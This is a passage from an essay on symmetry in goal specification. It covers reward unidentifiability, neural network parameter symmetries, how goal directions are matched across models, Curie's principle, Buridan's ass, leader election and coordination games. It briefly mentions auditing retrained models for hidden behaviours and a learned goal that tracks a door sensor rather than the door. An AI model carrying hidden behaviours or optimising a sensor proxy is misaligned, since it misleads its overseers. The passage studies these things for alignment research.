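If we see the person choose the cushion, they may like cushions and be good at getting what they like, or they may like hot stoves and be perfectly bad at getting them. More observations won't tell us which, because the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same behaviour in every situation. Swapping one pair for the other is a symmetry of our explanations of the person, but it changes the reward function. Unlike adding a constant to R, multiplying it by −1 reverses every preference.

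Complexity gives little reason to reject the second explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and negating both parts adds very little code. Someone could invent a programming language in which the correct pair is very short, but they would have to know the correct pair first.

The simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are also bad ones. In one, the person values nothing and has a planner that produces their behaviour whatever the reward. In another, everything the person does is exactly what they want. Explanations we would consider reasonable have to describe human biases in detail, so they are probably more complex. Without any assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits the behaviour, so whatever an agent does, it can't rule out a regret at least half the worst possible.

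People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would exclude the anti-greedy planner. The assumption seems very safe, but it doesn't come from the behaviour alone.

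The theorem is about rewards, not feelings, so it doesn't show that Reverse is possible. A functionalist can accept the theorem and still say that people dislike what they consistently avoid, which is an assumption of the kind the theorem requires.

### What a structural translation can carry over

A purely structural translation preserves how many experiences a person can distinguish, how similar they are, what causes them and what they lead to. If functionalists are right, there is nothing else to preserve, and an agent can identify pain in its new model by the role pain plays. But if two experiences could be swapped without changing any of this structure, a structural translation can't preserve which experience plays which role.

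Swapping colours makes no difference to most goals about colour. Someone who wants a red front door will be happy with the paint they call red, whatever it looks like to them. But a structural translation might lose the goal of someone who wants a friend to see a sunset exactly as they do.

The loss could be much worse for valence. Suppose an agent's utility function U is the total felt goodness of everyone's experiences, with pain counting as negative. Swapping pleasure and pain for everyone turns U into −U. The average of the two is zero in every situation, so an agent that used the orbit average would be indifferent between curing a migraine and causing one. A quotient would keep only what the swap leaves unchanged, such as how intense people's feelings are.

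That average gives the two translations equal weight, which is hard to justify. If each person has a probability q of being like Reverse, an experience that would normally have value v has an expected value of

(1 − q)v + q(−v) = (1 − 2q)v.

If q is 1%, this is 0.98v. As long as q is below one half and the same for everyone, the agent still ranks options in the same order by their effects on feelings. The doubt only makes feelings count slightly less relative to its other goals.

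The agent can't work out what q is from behaviour. Each of us has one sample of pain, our own, and we assume that people with similar brains feel something similar when they behave similarly. This assumption works like the sample screw, except that nobody can compare two people's pains directly to check it. The assumption also has less support for creatures whose nervous systems are very unlike ours.

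An agent could avoid the problem by aiming to give people what they choose, because their choices are the same under both translations. But it would then reproduce their mistakes, such as picking up a pan without realising it is hot. To correct a mistake, the agent has to know what the person was trying to achieve, which requires an assumption about which of their feelings are pleasure and which are pain.

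## Matching goals between neural networks

When an agent is a neural network, its goal may exist only as numbers inside the network. If a second network replaces the first, someone has to find the same goal in the second network's numbers. This is difficult because networks have many exact symmetries, so two networks can behave identically even when their numbers are very different. Most research on these symmetries is about merging networks or explaining how they work, but the same mathematics has consequences for goals.

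### Reordering units and flipping signs

A simple network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₁, applies a function σ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the results by a second matrix W₂. The numbers in the middle are called hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. Let P be a matrix that rearranges them. If we replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂P⁻¹, the output is

W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x) = W₂P⁻¹Pσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x),

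the same as before. As *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains, the first step works because σ treats every unit alike, so we can rearrange the units before or after applying it.

Many older networks use tanh for σ, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can also reverse the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit without changing the network's output. A layer of N units therefore has 2^N × N! equivalent versions, according to *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011). That gives 2³ × 3! = 48 versions for three units and about 10^188 for a hundred.

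Most other changes fail because σ acts on one unit at a time. Suppose two tanh units receive the numbers 2 and 0. Applying tanh and then rotating the result by 45 degrees gives about (0.68, 0.68), but rotating first gives about (0.89, 0.89). A quarter turn gives the same result in either order because it only exchanges the units and reverses one sign. The changes that work for two tanh units are exactly the eight symmetries of a square.

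Other choices of σ allow different changes to the weights, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the main ones. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, we can't flip signs, but we can multiply the weights into a unit by any positive number if we divide the weights out of it by the same number. Without σ, we can apply any invertible matrix between the two layers, followed by its inverse.

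### Rotating a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have much more freedom. For each piece of text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through matrices and adds its result back. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, show that we can replace every state x of the stream with Qx, where Q is any rotation, with or without a reflection. The matrices that read the stream undo Q, and those that write to it apply Q.

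The only obstacle to rotating the stream is a normalisation step that rescales it to a standard length and multiplies each number by a learned factor. Rotation doesn't change the length, and we can move the learned factors into the next matrix before rotating. The rotated transformer then gives the same output as the original for every input. These rotated versions form a continuum, with 130,816 independent angles of rotation for a stream of 512 numbers.

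The hidden units between the matrices of a transformer's feed-forward layers don't have this freedom, because a function acts on each separately. We can still reorder them and, in many current models, rescale them. In the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, we can reorder the parallel "heads". Within a head, we can multiply the "query" matrix by an invertible matrix and compensate in the "key" matrix, because only the product of the two matters. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) uses rotations of this kind to match networks before merging them.

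### Finding a direction again

Researchers often look for a concept in a network as a direction w, and use the dot product w·x to measure how strongly a state x expresses it. Suppose w·x measures how well a situation satisfies an agent's goal. If a second network represents the same situation as Qx, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, then the goal's direction in that network is Qw, because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x.

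For example, let w be (1, 0) and let Q be an anticlockwise quarter turn. The state (3, 5) has value 3. In the second network this state is (−5, 3) and the goal is (0, 1), which again gives 3. If we used w there instead, we would get −5.

We can also change the network's behaviour by adding a direction to its state, which researchers call steering. Directions for reading and steering change in the same way under a rotation, but not under a stretch. If the second network doubles the first number in every state, we have to halve the first number in a direction for reading and double it in a direction for steering.

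In practice we have to find Q. Suppose we have a cloud of states from each network but don't know which states correspond. The candidates are then all the rotations and reflections that turn the first cloud into the second. If the first cloud is the square of points (±1, ±1), there are eight. If it is the rectangle (±2, ±1), there are four. An irregular cloud leaves only one. The number of rival goals also depends on w:

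| First cloud | Candidates for Q | Rival goals if w = (1, 0) | Rival goals if w = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Rectangle | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Irregular | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the rectangle and w = (1, 0), the two candidate goals are opposites, so an agent with the wrong one would pursue the worst outcomes. The same can happen with an irregular cloud if we record only how widely it spreads in each direction. We can then match the widest direction in one network with the widest in the other, but we can't tell which end is which. With d directions of different widths, that leaves 2^d candidates.

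Information about how states change can help narrow the candidates. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2025) cites a proof that a network needs to see transitions between states, as well as observations, to learn a representation based on the world's symmetries. In the square cloud, if we know an action that takes each corner to the next one clockwise, and we can observe the same action in the second network, only four of the eight candidates remain.

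Paired examples help more. If a text puts the first network at the corner (1, 1) and we see where the same text puts the second network, two candidates for Q are left. A second text that puts the first network at a neighbouring corner then determines Q. In d dimensions, d pairs are enough if there is no noise and none of the states is a linear combination of the others. We can run two language models on the same texts, so such pairs are usually easy to get.

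### Matching weights

We can also match two networks by their weights. Researchers have mostly done this to merge networks by averaging their weights, which fails if the networks' units are in different orders. Take a network with two ReLU units. The first has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1, so the network's output always equals its input. A copy with the two units swapped behaves identically. But if we average the two networks' weights, every weight becomes zero, and the merged network always outputs zero. If we first put the copy's units back in order, averaging leaves the weights unchanged.

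In real networks, we don't know the right order of the units. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) introduced weight matching, which looks for the order that makes one network's weights most similar to the other's. Li and Shen extend the method to transformers. They first find the rotation of the residual stream that best aligns the weights connected to it. They then match attention heads by comparing products of their matrices, which the heads' internal symmetries leave unchanged, and finally match the hidden units. Each step affects the others, so one can repeat them.

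Weight matching doesn't measure how well the averaged network performs, so later methods adjust the rotations and other continuous changes to reduce that network's errors. Li and Shen adjust both networks instead of keeping one fixed. They measure success by the "loss barrier", which is how much worse the network gets along a straight line from one set of weights to the other. Language models with 160 million parameters had a barrier close to zero on Wikipedia text, and those with billions of parameters had only small barriers. A large image classifier stayed above 69% accuracy along the entire path.

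A low barrier suggests that the method has matched most of the important parts correctly. It is weaker evidence that the method has matched a particular goal correctly, because the average error on Wikipedia text could stay low even if the method mismatched a direction that rarely matters there. A better test would apply the translated direction to situations whose value we know.

### Matching activations

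*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random start. Pythia-70m is a small language model with 512 numbers in its residual stream. McCann ran the same texts through pairs of copies and calculated the rotation that best turned one copy's activations into the other's. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so knowing a direction's coordinates in one copy gives almost no information about its coordinates in another.

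To test the rotations, McCann used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. A score of 1 means the autoencoder reconstructs the states perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average state. An autoencoder trained on one copy scored between −2.11 and 0.75 on the others, depending on the layer. After rotation, it scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

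McCann concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function up to a rotation. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the scores. In a smaller network that McCann also studied, the autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same average and spread as the real states, so a high score doesn't show that individual concepts correspond. A more direct test is whether a dictionary direction is active on the same words in both copies of Pythia. The average correlation rose from almost zero before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, which is still far from a perfect match.

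McCann also found that the dictionaries of separately trained autoencoders looked very similar even without rotation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 between best matches (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). This is puzzling because if the copies differ by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 directions should typically reach only about 0.16. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random values and didn't move far from them. McCann considers the similarity misleading evidence that two networks have learned the same concepts, and it would be equally misleading evidence that a goal has the same direction in both.

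The smaller networks track nested brackets, and five of them share the same fixed input and output weights. A direction that changed the first network's estimate of nesting depth worked almost equally well in the others without rotation. The shared output weights read the depth from that direction, so they served as a common standard. A direction related to closing brackets had no such standard and disrupted the other networks when moved without rotation. In Pythia, where the copies share no weights, each of the three directions McCann moved without rotation changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's.

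The small networks also differ in ways that the known symmetries don't explain. After aligning them as well as possible, McCann used the effect of disabling each component in one network to predict the effect in another. The correlation was only 0.52 to 0.69, although the networks behaved almost identically. A goal in one of them may therefore have no exact counterpart in another.

Sometimes we have no pairs, for instance if we have a database of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts) but not the texts themselves. A 2025 method called vec2vec can still learn to translate embeddings between models. It trains a translator so that translated embeddings resemble the other model's own, distances between texts stay about the same, and translating an embedding there and back recovers the original. If the cloud of embeddings were exactly symmetric, several translators would satisfy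 these conditions equally well. The method's success suggests that real text embeddings are irregular enough to avoid this ambiguity, much as people's similarity ratings were for most colours.

### Any algorithm in any network

The maps so far have been rotations or other linear functions, like Lang and Forré's translations, except for vec2vec's translator, which is a non-linear neural network. More flexible maps could find concepts that a network stores in a more complicated way, but they can also seem to find concepts that the network doesn't have.

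In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study this problem for explanations that match a network with a simpler algorithm. To test such an explanation, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. A map specifies which part to copy. If that part stores one of the algorithm's variables, the output should change as the algorithm predicts.

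"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that without limits on the map, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states. The state then contains all the information about the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm by itself. In the paper's experiments, such maps achieved 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, using the task of working out who receives something in a sentence. An untrained model can't do this task.

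If we used maps like these to look for an agent's goal in a new network, we could find that goal, its opposite or any other. Restricting the search to linear maps prevents this but could miss a goal that the network doesn't store linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance the two risks. They found that simpler maps become sufficient as a network is trained, so the complexity of the map provides some evidence about whether the goal is in the network. A sensible check would be to search for the goal in an untrained copy of the new network too. If the search succeeds there, the goal probably comes from the map.

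Even a map that passes this check may not give the only good explanation. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that many different algorithms can match the same network.

### Neurons as landmarks

The hidden neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers could make matching easier. We can't rotate them into one another without changing what the network computes, so if each neuron has a recognisable meaning, we could identify it in another network. For years, most researchers doubted that neurons had such meanings, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They trained sparse autoencoders to find more meaningful directions instead.

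Several results from 2026 favour neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoders do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A neuron has two poles because its positive and negative activations can do different things. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

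*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and a question about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

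Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the Qwen model's specialised "expert" layers, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

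*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each piece of text, and the largest about 286,000. Individual neurons could still be meaningful, but a full account of what a large model is doing may involve a great many of them.

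None of this removes the rotational freedom of the residual stream, which follows from the transformer's design whatever its neurons mean. But neurons give us a way to describe a direction that rotation doesn't affect. Each neuron writes to the stream by adding a multiple of a fixed vector. If we rotate the stream, the neuron is active on the same texts as before, and its vector v becomes Qv. Suppose we can write the goal as a combination of these vectors:

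w = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Then Qw = a₁Qv₁ + a₂Qv₂ + …, with the same coefficients. After matching the neurons and allowing for any rescaling, we can rebuild the goal in the second network without calculating Q.

Matching goals is easiest when the second network is a retrained version of the first, because its neurons usually keep their positions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared models neuron by neuron with their retrained versions and found that retraining reuses the neurons' existing functions. The comparison also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

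Networks trained separately, or of different sizes, may not have matching neurons. Cammarata found that a small image model might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If the goal involves the "car" neuron, we have to decide how to divide its coefficient among the larger model's car neurons. Like the extra cell in de Blanc's corridor, this is a difference between the models and not a symmetry of either.

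### What paired examples can't settle

We can't locate a direction in a network's residual stream from its outputs alone, because rotating the stream doesn't change the outputs. If two networks differ by a rotation, we can match their directions by comparing their activations on the same texts. But this only shows which quantity in one network corresponds to which in the other, and we may still be wrong about whether a matched quantity is the goal.

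Suppose a network has a tanh unit r for each option and chooses the option with the highest r. We can flip the signs so that it chooses the option with the lowest r instead, and its behaviour stays the same. A few paired examples reveal the flip, so we can translate between the two versions. But even with all the weights and activations, we can't tell whether the original network wants r to be high and succeeds, or wants it to be low and always fails. The same ambiguity arises with Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy and anti-greedy planners.

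A second difficulty arises when the new network distinguishes things that the old one didn't, as in Armstrong's example of the red cubes. The old network might have one number for whether a door is shut, while the new one has separate numbers for the door and for the sensor that watches it. If the sensor was right in every example, both new numbers match the old one equally well. An example with a broken sensor would separate them, but the old network's number depends only on the sensor, so it would match the new number for the sensor even if the programmer cared about the door. To find the right direction, the programmer has to check the door and label the example independently of either network.

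## Choosing between symmetric options

Suppose the programmer tells the agent in the five-cell corridor that either end will do. The goal is now invariant under reflection, so it doesn't matter which translation the agent uses. But an agent that starts in the central cell still has to choose a direction, and neither its model nor its goal favours one.

### Curie's principle

In 1894 the physicist Pierre Curie wrote that "the symmetry elements of the causes must be found in their effects". Norton (2016) explains in *Curie's Truism* that Curie was thinking of crystals, whose properties have to respect the symmetries of their lattice of atoms. In an electric field, the properties have to respect only the symmetries that the lattice and the field share.

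We can prove a version of the principle for decisions. Let a decision rule π take the agent's state x and utility function U, and give each action a the probability π(a | x, U). The rule is symmetric if renaming everything in its input only renames its output:

π(ga | gx, gU) = π(a | x, U),

where gU is the renamed utility function, so that (gU)(gx) = U(x). Now suppose that the state is symmetric, so gx = x, and that the utility function is invariant, so gU = U. Then

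π(ga | x, U) = π(ga | gx, gU) = π(a | x, U).

An action and its mirror image therefore have the same probability.

In the middle of the corridor, the agent can step left, step right or stay. A symmetric rule gives both steps the same probability p, so staying has probability 1 − 2p. If the rule is also deterministic, every action has a probability of 0 or 1. Since p can't be 1, it must be 0, and the agent stays in the middle forever. A symmetric rule that uses chance can set p to 1/2 instead. After one step the state is no longer symmetric, so the agent can walk to the nearer end without any more randomness.

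If an end is worth 1 and the middle is worth 0, tossing a coin raises the agent's utility from 0 to 1. This is unusual, because an agent acting alone normally gains nothing by randomising. Always going left would be just as good as the coin, but that rule is not symmetric.

### Is the principle a truism?

Norton thinks Curie's principle is true only in a trivial sense. If the causes have a symmetry, and the link between causes and effects preserves it, then the effects have it too. The only difficulty is deciding what to count as a cause or an effect, and Norton denies that there is a single correct way to do this.

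For example, if someone throws a ball horizontally, its initial velocity stays the same when we rotate it about its own direction. The ball's path doesn't have this symmetry, because it curves downwards. We can keep the principle by counting the gravitational field among the causes, but we could also treat "downwards" as part of the law. Similarly, if an agent follows the rule "when in doubt, go left", the asymmetry has to be somewhere, but we can either treat the rule as an asymmetric law or count it among the causes.

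A radioactive atom can be perfectly spherical and still emit a particle in one particular direction. The principle fails if we count that single emission as the effect, but it holds if we count the probability distribution over directions, which is uniform. The proof for decision rules is about probabilities, so it still holds when a coin flip sends the agent left.

Bryan Roberts's *The simple failure of Curie's Principle* (2012) gives a counterexample to a common formulation of the principle, on which deterministic, symmetric laws always turn a symmetric state into another symmetric state. A weight on a compressed spring starts at rest. Time reversal keeps positions the same and reverses velocities, so it leaves this state unchanged, and the laws of the spring are also symmetric under time reversal. But a moment later the weight is moving, and time reversal would reverse its velocity, so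 the later state isn't symmetric. Time reversal still exchanges the state t seconds after the start with the state t seconds before it. The counterexample doesn't affect the proof for decision rules, because automorphisms of a world model can't run actions backwards.

Roberts (2016), in *Curie's hazard*, argues that physicists used failures of Curie's principle to discover that the weak force violates mirror symmetry. In the cobalt experiment, the uneven emission of electrons revealed an asymmetry in the law itself. We can reason the same way about an agent. If a robot turns left at 100 symmetric junctions in a row, its state, its utility function or its rule almost certainly has an asymmetry that we missed. Language models that always answer with the same letter when both options are identical must also have an asymmetry.

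Some systems seem to lose their symmetry without any such cause, which physicists call spontaneous symmetry breaking. A hot magnet that favours no direction becomes magnetised in a random direction as it cools. The science journal Inference gives the example of a sharp pencil balanced on its tip, which falls whichever way a random disturbance pushes it. Norton notes that philosophers dispute whether the magnet is a counterexample to the principle, since one can always look for an asymmetry that nobody has noticed. A real robot in the middle of a corridor would probably have one, such as a slightly worn wheel.

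### Picking and choosing

Buridan's ass, named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, is a hungry donkey midway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to prefer either bale, so it supposedly starves. In a 1977 paper, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, in which our preferences determine what we take, from picking, in which we take something without preferring it. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein describes the paper as a major influence on his work.

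Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none, so you have a reason to take a sweet but no reason to take a particular one. Leibniz wrote that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", because a choice needs a reason. The choice to take a sweet has one. The donkey can likewise choose to eat and then pick a bale. If it starves, it has treated its indifference between the bales as indifference between eating and not eating.

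Ullmann-Margalit points out that picking isn't always trivial. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two patients in the same condition has to pick between them, although a life may depend on it.

Picking also differs from making a hard choice (Chang 2017). In a hard choice, such as one between careers in music and mathematics, the options differ in many ways, but our reasons don't settle which to choose. If one of two identical sweets became slightly larger, you would have a reason to take it, but a slightly higher salary for mathematicians might not settle the choice of career. An agent therefore shouldn't treat every unresolved comparison as a tie.

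Chang has also suggested that we can simply feel like having one of two identical things, such as a particular can on a supermarket shelf. We would then want that very can, not a feature that distinguishes it. Chappell replies in *Desiring Thisness* (2008) that we wouldn't care if God secretly switched the cans, so we can't have wanted the can's bare identity. Chappell adds that Chang's broader argument, that a desire can itself be a reason, doesn't require such a desire. It only requires two options that don't differ in any important way except that we want one of them.

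### Why the donkey may need more time

The donkey can get stuck even if it isn't exactly midway between the bales. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (2012) puts the bales at positions 0 and 1 and lets A(x) be the donkey's position after some fixed time if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If A is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in x make only tiny changes in A(x), it can't jump from 0 to 1, so there is a range of starting positions from which the donkey is still between the bales when the time runs out. This is true however much time we allow.

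The argument doesn't depend on how the donkey makes its decision, so a special rule for cases of doubt, such as tossing a coin, doesn't help. The donkey must first decide whether it is in doubt. Random vibrations make it practically impossible to starve the donkey on purpose, but they don't guarantee an escape, because they can push it towards the midpoint as well as away from it.

The delay is usually short. If the donkey's distance from the midpoint grows by a factor of e every second until it reaches a bale, and every starting position is equally likely, the probability that it needs more than t seconds is e^(−t). That is about one in 22,000 for ten seconds and one in 485 million for twenty. Lamport says that the probability of a long delay falls exponentially in a similar way in well-designed circuits, so engineers can make failures negligible by allowing a little extra time.

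Computers need this extra time when they check for signals from other devices. If the computer reads a signal that is changing from 0 to 5 volts, a wire may carry 2.5 volts, which some circuits will read as a 0 and others as a 1. It makes little difference whether the computer responds to the signal now or slightly later, but all its circuits have to register the same value. Lamport thinks indecision could also cause accidents at railway crossings, though nobody knows how often. A driver who has just enough time to cross before a train arrives could hesitate too long, even though crossing and waiting would both have been safe.

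Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, make the argument rigorous for devices that turn a continuous range of inputs into a discrete decision. The argument's weak point is its assumption of continuity. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* warns that one has to prove that a device is continuous, because some reasonable models that combine discrete and continuous variables allow perfectly reliable decisions. Lamport accepts that no experiment could establish exact continuity and concludes only that some decisions may take much longer than expected.

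### Coins, labels and delay

Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes four ways of deciding when reasons run out: picking, randomising, deferring and judging. For an agent with an exactly symmetric decision, the main options compare as follows:

| Way out | Advantage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | It treats mirrored options equally | Agents that need to match may get different results |
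| Use an irrelevant label, such as "left" | It is quick, and the agent can repeat it | Other agents may use different labels, and the agent may start to value the label |
| Wait | New information may break the tie | There may be no new information, and waiting may be costly |

Waiting is the only one of these that also helps with near-ties. Lamport's example is a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who must pass it on one side or the other. If the driver keeps up speed, some starting positions lead straight into the tree. A driver who can slow down and stop will never hit it, but may sit in front of it for a long time. So an agent that can wait safely should do so rather than rush a close decision. But in an exactly symmetric situation, a deterministic agent that waits for a change in itself will wait forever.

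An agent can sometimes avoid the decision by blending the options. Lamport suggests that someone who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream have half of each. Blending doesn't work in the corridor, where half of each option leaves the agent in the middle.

### Electing a leader

Symmetry can make some tasks impossible for several agents. Suppose identical processors, with no names or other distinguishing features, form a ring, and each can send messages only to its neighbours. They need to elect exactly one of themselves as leader. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that they can't do this deterministically.

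The lecture notes *Leader election* give a short proof. All the processors start in the same state and run the same program, so in every round they send and receive the same messages and move to the same new state. If one processor declares itself the leader, they all do, even if they know the size of the ring. This is the principle for decision rules again, with a rotation of the ring as the symmetry.

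The processors can choose a leader if each has a different number. Each processor can send its number clockwise and pass on only numbers larger than its own. Only the largest number travels all the way round, so the processor that receives its own number back becomes the leader.

Another solution is to choose at random. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe a way to do this when the processors know the size of the ring. If *a* processors are still in the contest, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, and each candidate sends a token around the ring. Every processor counts the tokens to learn how many candidates there are. If there is one, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they continue, and if there are none, all *a* processors try again.

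With two processors, exactly one becomes a candidate half the time, so the method takes two rounds on average. For large rings, the average is about 2.44 rounds. But no number of rounds guarantees a leader, because the coins could keep giving every processor the same result. With two processors, the chance of still having no leader after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

An agent that has to split a task with an exact copy of itself has the same problem. If both reason deterministically from the same information, they will choose the same half.

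### The lever game

In leader election the agents have to do different things, but in other problems they have to do the same thing without agreeing on it beforehand. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, introduced a game with ten levers, in which two players earn something only if they pull the same one. If every lever pays 1 and the players share no labels for the levers, they can only pull at random, so they match with probability 1/10 and earn 0.1 on average.

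Now reduce the pay of one lever to 0.9. If both players pull one of the other nine at random, there are 81 equally likely combinations, of which nine match, so they earn 9/81 = 1/9 on average. If both pull the odd lever, they always match and earn 0.9. More generally, if each pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, they earn an average of

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

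This is highest at q = 1 and only about 0.25 at q = 1/2. Making one lever worse raises the best they can achieve from 0.1 to 0.9, because both can see which lever is different. The odd lever remains the best option as long as it pays more than 1/9.

Agents that train together never discover this. They settle on one of the nine better levers by accident and score 1 with each other, but fail with partners from a separate training run. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues train each agent with a partner whose levers have been randomly relabelled. They prove that an agent's average score is then the same as if each player picked at random, with equal probability, from all the relabelled versions of its strategy. An agent can then do well only with a strategy that doesn't depend on labels, and in the lever game it learns to pull the odd lever. Agents trained this way also scored higher with independently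 trained partners in the card game Hanabi. Treutlein and colleagues describe the original proof that the method is optimal as informal.

Later research looks for other asymmetries that agents can share. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a focal point, an option that people expect each other to pick, in terms of orbits. If only one option forms an orbit by itself, as the odd lever does, it is the focal point. If the players see nine identical levers in a row but don't agree on which end is left, the middle lever is the focal point, because reversing the row moves all the others. If several options are alone in their orbits, the players also have to agree on which one stands out most.

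*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that Hu and colleagues' method can exploit only the environment's existing symmetries. The paper adds shared attention as a signal, which can help even when there are no symmetries. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) links greater randomness in policies to respect for the task's symmetries.

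Predicting the other agent doesn't always help. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that identical language-model agents in a cooking game all went to the same station, and none prepared the ingredients that station needed. When an agent tried to predict a copy of itself, the prediction reproduced its own uncertainty about which of several equally good targets to pursue. The agents did better when they divided the work according to asymmetries in the scene.

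*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) quotes an attempt by the language model Claude Opus 4.5 that shows how easy it is to overlook a symmetry. Two players repeatedly pull one of five levers, which are numbered differently for each player, and neither knows the other's numbering. After each round, each player sees, in their own numbering, which lever the other pulled. Opus 4.5 correctly noted that exactly one player should switch to the other's lever. It proposed that each player start with their own lever 1, then switch if the other's lever has a higher number.

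This rule fails unless the players match in the first round. Otherwise, each sees the other on a lever with a number above 1, so both switch and end up trading levers. Each now sees the other on lever 1, which is lower than their own number, so both stay forever. Their numberings differ, but the rule puts both players in the same position. If each player instead tossed a coin to decide whether to switch, exactly one would switch half the time, and they would match after two more rounds on average.

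### When a tie-break becomes a value

Using a label to break a tie is a convention, like fixing a gauge, and it is harmless only if the agent doesn't start to care about the label. Suppose an agent has to take one of two boxes, each worth 10, and its designer wants it to take the left one. The designer could tell it to compare the values first and use the label only if they are equal, or could add a bonus of 0.01 to the value of the left box.

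Both methods give the same result when the boxes are equal. If the left box is worth only 9.995, the first agent takes the right box, but the second still takes the left one. That loss is small, but if the second agent gets the bonus every time it takes a left box, it values taking 1,000 empty left boxes at 10 and would give up a full box worth 9.99 to take them.

Treating near-ties as ties is also risky. Suppose the agent ignores differences of less than 0.01 and breaks ties by choosing the box further to the left. Someone could offer it a series of boxes, each further left than the last and worth 0.005 less. After 100 trades it would have lost 0.5, although it treated every trade as a tie.

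We can test for an unwanted value by making the agent's usual pick slightly worse. If the agent still takes it, the label matters to the agent. We can also use Chappell's test and switch the identical options after the agent has picked one. An agent with a harmless tie-break has no reason to switch them back. But an agent that has already taken a step towards the left end of the corridor has a reason to keep going, because that end is now closer. For a convention between several agents, we can test whether an agent gives it up when the others do. For example, someone who drives on the right only to match other drivers will drive on the left in Britain.

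These tests apply to one decision at a time, so they can miss a value that depends on the pattern of decisions. Suppose two patients have the same condition, and a doctor has one dose to give each day. If the doctor always picks the patient in the left-hand bed, each day's decision, taken alone, is between equally good options, but after 100 days one patient has had every dose. If the doctor's utility function is defined over whole histories and gives weight to equal treatment, this tie-break lowers utility. Tossing a coin would give each patient about 50 doses. Alternating would give them exactly 50, and the doctor would have to choose arbitrarily only on the first day.
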